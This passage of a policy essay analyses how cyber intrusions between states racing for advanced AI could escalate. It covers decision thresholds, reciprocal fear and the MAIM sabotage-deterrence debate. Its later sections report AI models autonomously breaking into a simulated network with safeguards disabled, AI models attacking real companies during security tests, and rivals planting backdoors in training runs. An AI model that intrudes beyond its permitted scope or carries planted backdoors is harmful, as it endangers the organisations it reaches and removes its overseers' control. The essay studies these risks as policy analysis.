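Each side then has a reason to attack early that it didn't have before A's first probe. This loop can start between governments that have never discussed the matter, unlike Daley's, which operates inside an agreement and in which restricted data leads to demands for more access. None of the steps is automatic. If A never notices B's intruders, for example, the loop stops at the second step and both sides end up better informed.

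### How much suspicion is enough

Whether B goes further depends on what it could gain and lose. Let p be B's estimate of the chance that A is hostile. If A is harmless, acting against it costs B an amount C, which includes any retaliation it provokes. If A is hostile, acting spares B a loss L. On average, acting is better than doing nothing when

pL > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C/(C + L).

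In the earlier illustration, after finding an intrusion, B estimated a 14% chance that A was hostile. If L is nine times C, B should act at any estimate above 10%, so 14% is enough. If L is only four times C, the threshold is 20% and B should hold back.

Each possible response has its own threshold. The values of C and L below are invented:

| B's response | C | L | Threshold | Is 14% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
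| Close the foothold and replace passwords | 1 | 49 | 2% | Yes |
| Retrain the model | 10 | 90 | 10% | Yes |
| Break into A's network | 20 | 80 | 20% | No |
| Sabotage A's AI project | 100 | 150 | 40% | No |
| Bomb A's data centre | 900 | 225 | 80% | No |

With these numbers, a B that follows the rule only repairs its own systems. But suppose B becomes convinced that A's project will soon give A lasting dominance, and raises its estimate of the loss from 150 to 1,000. The threshold for sabotage falls to about 9%, so 14% is enough. If B put the loss at 6,000, the threshold even for bombing would be only 13%. B could reach this point just by changing its mind about what AI can do, without learning anything new about A's intentions.

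The rule leaves out the chance that an attack fails. If sabotage works half the time, L is half as large. It also leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence. Suppose L is nine times C and B could learn for certain whether A is hostile by investigating for a month, but a hostile A has a probability w of striking first. Acting at once is worth about 0.43C to B on average, while waiting is worth about 1.29(1 − w)C, so B should wait unless w is more than two-thirds. If the investigation has only an even chance of giving an answer, B should wait only if w is less than a third.

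B can tolerate a good deal of suspicion if it expects to have time to investigate, but it may attack if it thinks A could strike within days.

### When each side fears the other's fear

B also has to consider that a peaceful A might strike because it fears B. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Suppose 10% of rivals are hostile and will strike whatever happens. The rest will strike only if they think they are likely enough to be struck first, but "likely enough" varies from one rival to another, and neither side knows the other's threshold. If each side currently puts the chance of being struck at q, it can work out how a peaceful rival with the same fear would behave and revise its estimate to

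0.1 + 0.9 × F(q),

where F(q) is the share of peaceful rivals whose threshold is below q. Each side can then repeat the calculation with the new estimate. The result depends heavily on where the thresholds lie:

| Round of reasoning | Thresholds spread evenly from 20% to 100%, after a scare | Thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 55%, with no scare |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
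| 2 | 11% | 35% |
| 3 | 10% | 64% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% |

In the middle column, discovering an intrusion frightens both sides, but each realises that few peaceful rivals would attack at that level of fear, so their fear subsides. In the right-hand column, there is no intrusion and the rivals are no more hostile, but they have more to lose by waiting. Some would strike at a 10% risk of being attacked, which raises the risk for everyone else, until all of them expect an attack.

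Governments don't reason this neatly, and most would stop well before the fourth round. But the table shows why the same probe could be harmless between one pair of rivals and disastrous between another.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more hopeful about rivals' ability to get into each other's AI projects. Their proposed regime, MAIM, relies on that access to keep the peace.

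Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, could invent weapons fast enough to dominate its rivals, perhaps even those with nuclear arsenals. The most likely route to this is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation builds a better one. Other states couldn't trust the winner's promises and would also worry that it might lose control of the AI, so they would threaten to sabotage any such project, starting with mild cyberattacks and escalating to physical force if those failed. A state that expected this would have little reason to start such a project.

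In the cybersecurity dilemma, B is less safe because A can get into its network. Under MAIM, that same weakness reassures A. If A can watch B's project and stop it at any time, A doesn't have to act on its first suspicion. In the earlier calculation, w is then close to zero.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats this as a matter of timing. Breakout time is how long a state needs to advance in secret from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. The regime is stable only if

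time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

If B needs eight months to break out, and A needs three months to notice and two to sabotage the project, A has three months to spare. If automated research cuts B's breakout time to four months, A has to act before it has proof. The two sides could restore the margin by letting each other monitor more, as states did by allowing reconnaissance flights under the Treaty on Open Skies. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres or deleting models that can do AI research, though verifying that a rival has deleted a model looks difficult.

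MAIM's proponents want states to preserve this mutual vulnerability. States would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would tell each other which projects they wouldn't tolerate, and would avoid fortifying their laboratories in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. Security would have to keep out terrorists and criminals while leaving a rival government able to break in.

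A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that stealing a model's weights is a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. By that reasoning, copying B's model could have calmed A by giving it the same capability, but B would be right to treat the copying as an attack, even though A changed nothing.

MAIM also assumes that states use their access only to stop bids for dominance. But B's model may guard B's military network as well as help design the next model. A backdoor that A planted to halt B's research could also disable B's defences in an ordinary war over territory, so B can't leave its research open to sabotage without also risking its defences.

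### Objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can't see each other's progress well enough. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones. Dozens of separate teams may be developing AI at scattered sites, and a state that fears sabotage will try to look further behind than it is.

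The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new design and find out too late. Arnold expects each side to know that the other faces the same choice, which leads to the kind of reasoning in the right-hand column above: they will attack if they think we are close, so we must attack first. More spying isn't a simple fix, because what A's spies learn about how near B is to superintelligence may also help A get there. Arnold still regards MAIM as a useful start, and wants states to track more indicators and agree on clearer thresholds for action.

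Wildeford and Delaney find that MAIM lacks most of what supports nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so a state can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. A country hit by a nuclear strike usually knows who launched it and can still retaliate, whereas a country whose systems are sabotaged may not know who was responsible or whether its own means of attack still work. The threats may also be hard to believe. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders could decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that.

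Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote in their reply. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and suffers an attack, so it may as well carry on and hope the attack fails. This objection is strongest if the threatened state has to stop alone. If both sides stop, the state that gives in at least gains protection from its rival's AI.

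### The reply from MAIM's proponents

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States will spy on each other and prepare sabotage because that is what their intelligence services are for. MAIM would add an agreed ladder of responses, regular talks and eventually verification, so that a state could show its alarm with a small attack before considering a large one.

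They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons. MAIM works by prevention, so it needs neither a surviving arsenal nor proof of who carried out an attack. Red lines can be vague. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a military response, yet no rival has tried to find out. They say that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to intervene.

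The first reply is right that poor visibility would be dangerous with or without MAIM. But under MAIM, states would also keep their projects open to sabotage and accept attacks on them as normal, which would give each side more means to strike first. Whether MAIM makes war less likely depends on whether the talks and verification begin before the sabotage.

The reply about attribution is weaker. A state may not need to know who sabotaged its project to be deterred, but it will still want to know whom to punish. Delaney suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia might have more reason to sabotage American AI than China does, because it has little hope of competing. If Russia sabotaged an American project and the United States blamed China, deterrence would have led to a conflict between two states that had both kept to the rules.

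Hendrycks and Khoja are least convincing on what a state should infer from secrecy. They argue that a rival confirms its belligerent intentions if it fortifies its project, refuses to negotiate and ignores milder attacks. A frightened state might do all of this too, especially after someone had begun sabotaging it. American officials misread Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in a similar way. If frightened rivals fortify their projects two-thirds as often as hostile ones, fortification is as weak a sign of hostility as the intrusion in the earlier illustration.

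Delaney divides the forecast behind MAIM into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

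Multiplying these estimates gives a chance of about 25% that sabotage restrains the leader as MAIM's proponents expect. The chance that China does serious damage and the United States doesn't back down is about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but if they are right, the regime would fail dangerously about twice for every three times it works.

Delaney also notes that China could plant backdoors in American training runs or merely claim that it had. The United States might then stop trusting its own models for military work. This form of sabotage takes unusually little effort, since a false claim could be enough, but it would also make every earlier Chinese intrusion look like an attack.

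Some RAND researchers prefer to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that rivals rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) draws on the Cold War developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry and recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient.

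Resilience lowers L, so B needs stronger evidence before it strikes. But a fortified laboratory is harder for A to see into or stop, which worries MAIM's proponents. The two camps mainly disagree about how much a lead in AI is worth. Resilience is the safer policy if a state that falls behind can catch up, but if whoever is first wins permanently, A may see B's resilience as preparation for winning.

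### Why cyber operations have rarely led to war

States have broken into each other's networks for decades with little sign of a spiral. In *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, published in 2019, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan gave four reasons. Each of them is weaker if the target is an AI that both sides think will be decisive:

| Why states have held back | What changes if the target is a decisive AI |
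|---|---|
| They often lack suitable access when they want to retaliate | A stolen copy, or AI that can break in quickly, may supply it |
| The effects of an attack are uncertain and usually limited | The effects are still uncertain, but one corrupted model could cost the rival its lead |
| Using a method reveals it and may end the spying it allowed | A state may accept this if it expects only one chance |
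| The harm is seldom great enough to justify a military response | The victim may believe its survival is at stake |

The nearest thing to a counterexample came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas's hackers were using. Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire, so the hacking didn't start the fighting.

Jason Healey and the security dilemma theorist Robert Jervis argued in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations can calm a conflict or inflame it, depending on the circumstances. In fairly peaceful times, hacking lets a state hurt its rival without killing anyone. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an air strike, and American forces attacked Iranian computer systems instead.

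In an acute crisis, the effect may reverse. An attack on the enemy's networks is most valuable as a surprise at the start of a war, so a state that expects a war has a reason to launch the attack early. Nearly all the reassuring evidence comes from calmer periods. It is good evidence that A's theft of B's model wouldn't cause a war in an ordinary year, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't cause one when B thinks A is months from superintelligence.

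Iran's nuclear programme is probably the closest precedent, and Hendrycks and Khoja use it as their example of prevention. Stuxnet didn't start a war, though American officials suspected that Iran's later attacks on American banks were partly a response. But sabotage didn't settle the dispute, and in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons to deter such a strike, which should make both sides more careful about using force and perhaps more willing to use sabotage, because it looks safer.

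All this depends on governments believing that AI will be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the main risks of that belief, particularly if the leading state can't convincingly promise not to dominate the others. They also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate its rivals completely. Wildeford and Delaney give reasons for such doubt: progress may stay gradual, the side that is behind may steal the best models, and states can probably protect enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. If these doubts are right and governments share them, L is much smaller and the record of restraint is a better guide. But the danger remains if governments wrongly believe that AI will be decisive. European leaders in 1914 acted on a similar mistake, the belief that attacking first would give them the advantage.

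### Intrusion becomes cheap

Borghard and Lonergan's point about access is already weaker. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every run they completed. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until that April, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026).

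The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy. A security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but this one didn't. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
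|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen in its earlier tests.

The test conditions favoured the attackers. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The test therefore can't show how often a real target would notice the intrusion, which matters because the loop begins only when the target notices. A laboratory that keeps its best model on an isolated network would also be harder to reach than a simulated company.

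Even so, at $168 a run, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs. A state could probe every laboratory, supplier and contractor connected to a rival's AI project, and so could many companies and criminal groups if they had such a model without its safeguards. B would then find more intrusions, perhaps most of them unrelated to A. Each would be weaker evidence of A's hostility, but B would have more chances to make a mistake. If B has a 1% chance of wrongly retaliating against each intrusion it finds, its chance of a needless confrontation in a given year is about 10% with ten intrusions and 63% with a hundred.

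When intrusion takes few resources, laboratories also find it harder to keep security at the level MAIM requires. They can't easily let in a rival government while keeping out criminals if both can use equally capable software.

Easy intrusion also has some calming effects. A state that can break into a rival's network within a day has less need to keep a foothold there for years in case of war, so it might leave fewer for the rival to find. But Stuxnet's designers still had to study particular centrifuges, and sabotaging a particular AI model would probably take preparation too. Defenders can also use the same AI systems to find and repair their own weaknesses. Until they do, easy intrusion seems more likely to speed up the loop than to slow it down, because a state that could suffer a break-in overnight will feel it has less time to investigate.

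### A channel for AI incidents

A quick explanation from A could stop the loop before B retaliates. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, China and the United States agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The dialogue was due to meet in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

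The text announcing the channel doesn't define an incident or specify what either side must disclose. Its most natural use seems to be for accidents like those of 2026, when AI models attacked real companies during security tests. If an American model had broken into a Chinese laboratory during such a test, the US government could have called promptly to explain what the logs couldn't show. But a government can't explain an intrusion it doesn't know about, and some developers took months to discover what their models had done. Governments will be able to use the channel only as quickly as companies detect what their AI agents have done and report it to them.

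States also have to be willing to talk to each other. In February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to China's defence minister after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and China declined.

The channel is less suited to deliberate inspection, because admitting to an intrusion would help B remove A from its network. The admission would be believable for the same reason, since a saboteur would be giving up its way in. Suppose 60% of peaceful intruders would disclose their access through the channel, but only 10% of hostile ones. If A disclosed, B's estimate of the chance that A was hostile would fall from 14% to about 3%.

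If A stayed silent, the estimate would rise to about 27%, because most peaceful intruders would have called. B would then act even if L were only four times C, whereas without a channel it would have held back. The channel wouldn't have this effect if almost no state used it to admit to spying, since B would then expect silence from everyone. But if some states began to explain their intrusions, those that kept quiet would look more dangerous.
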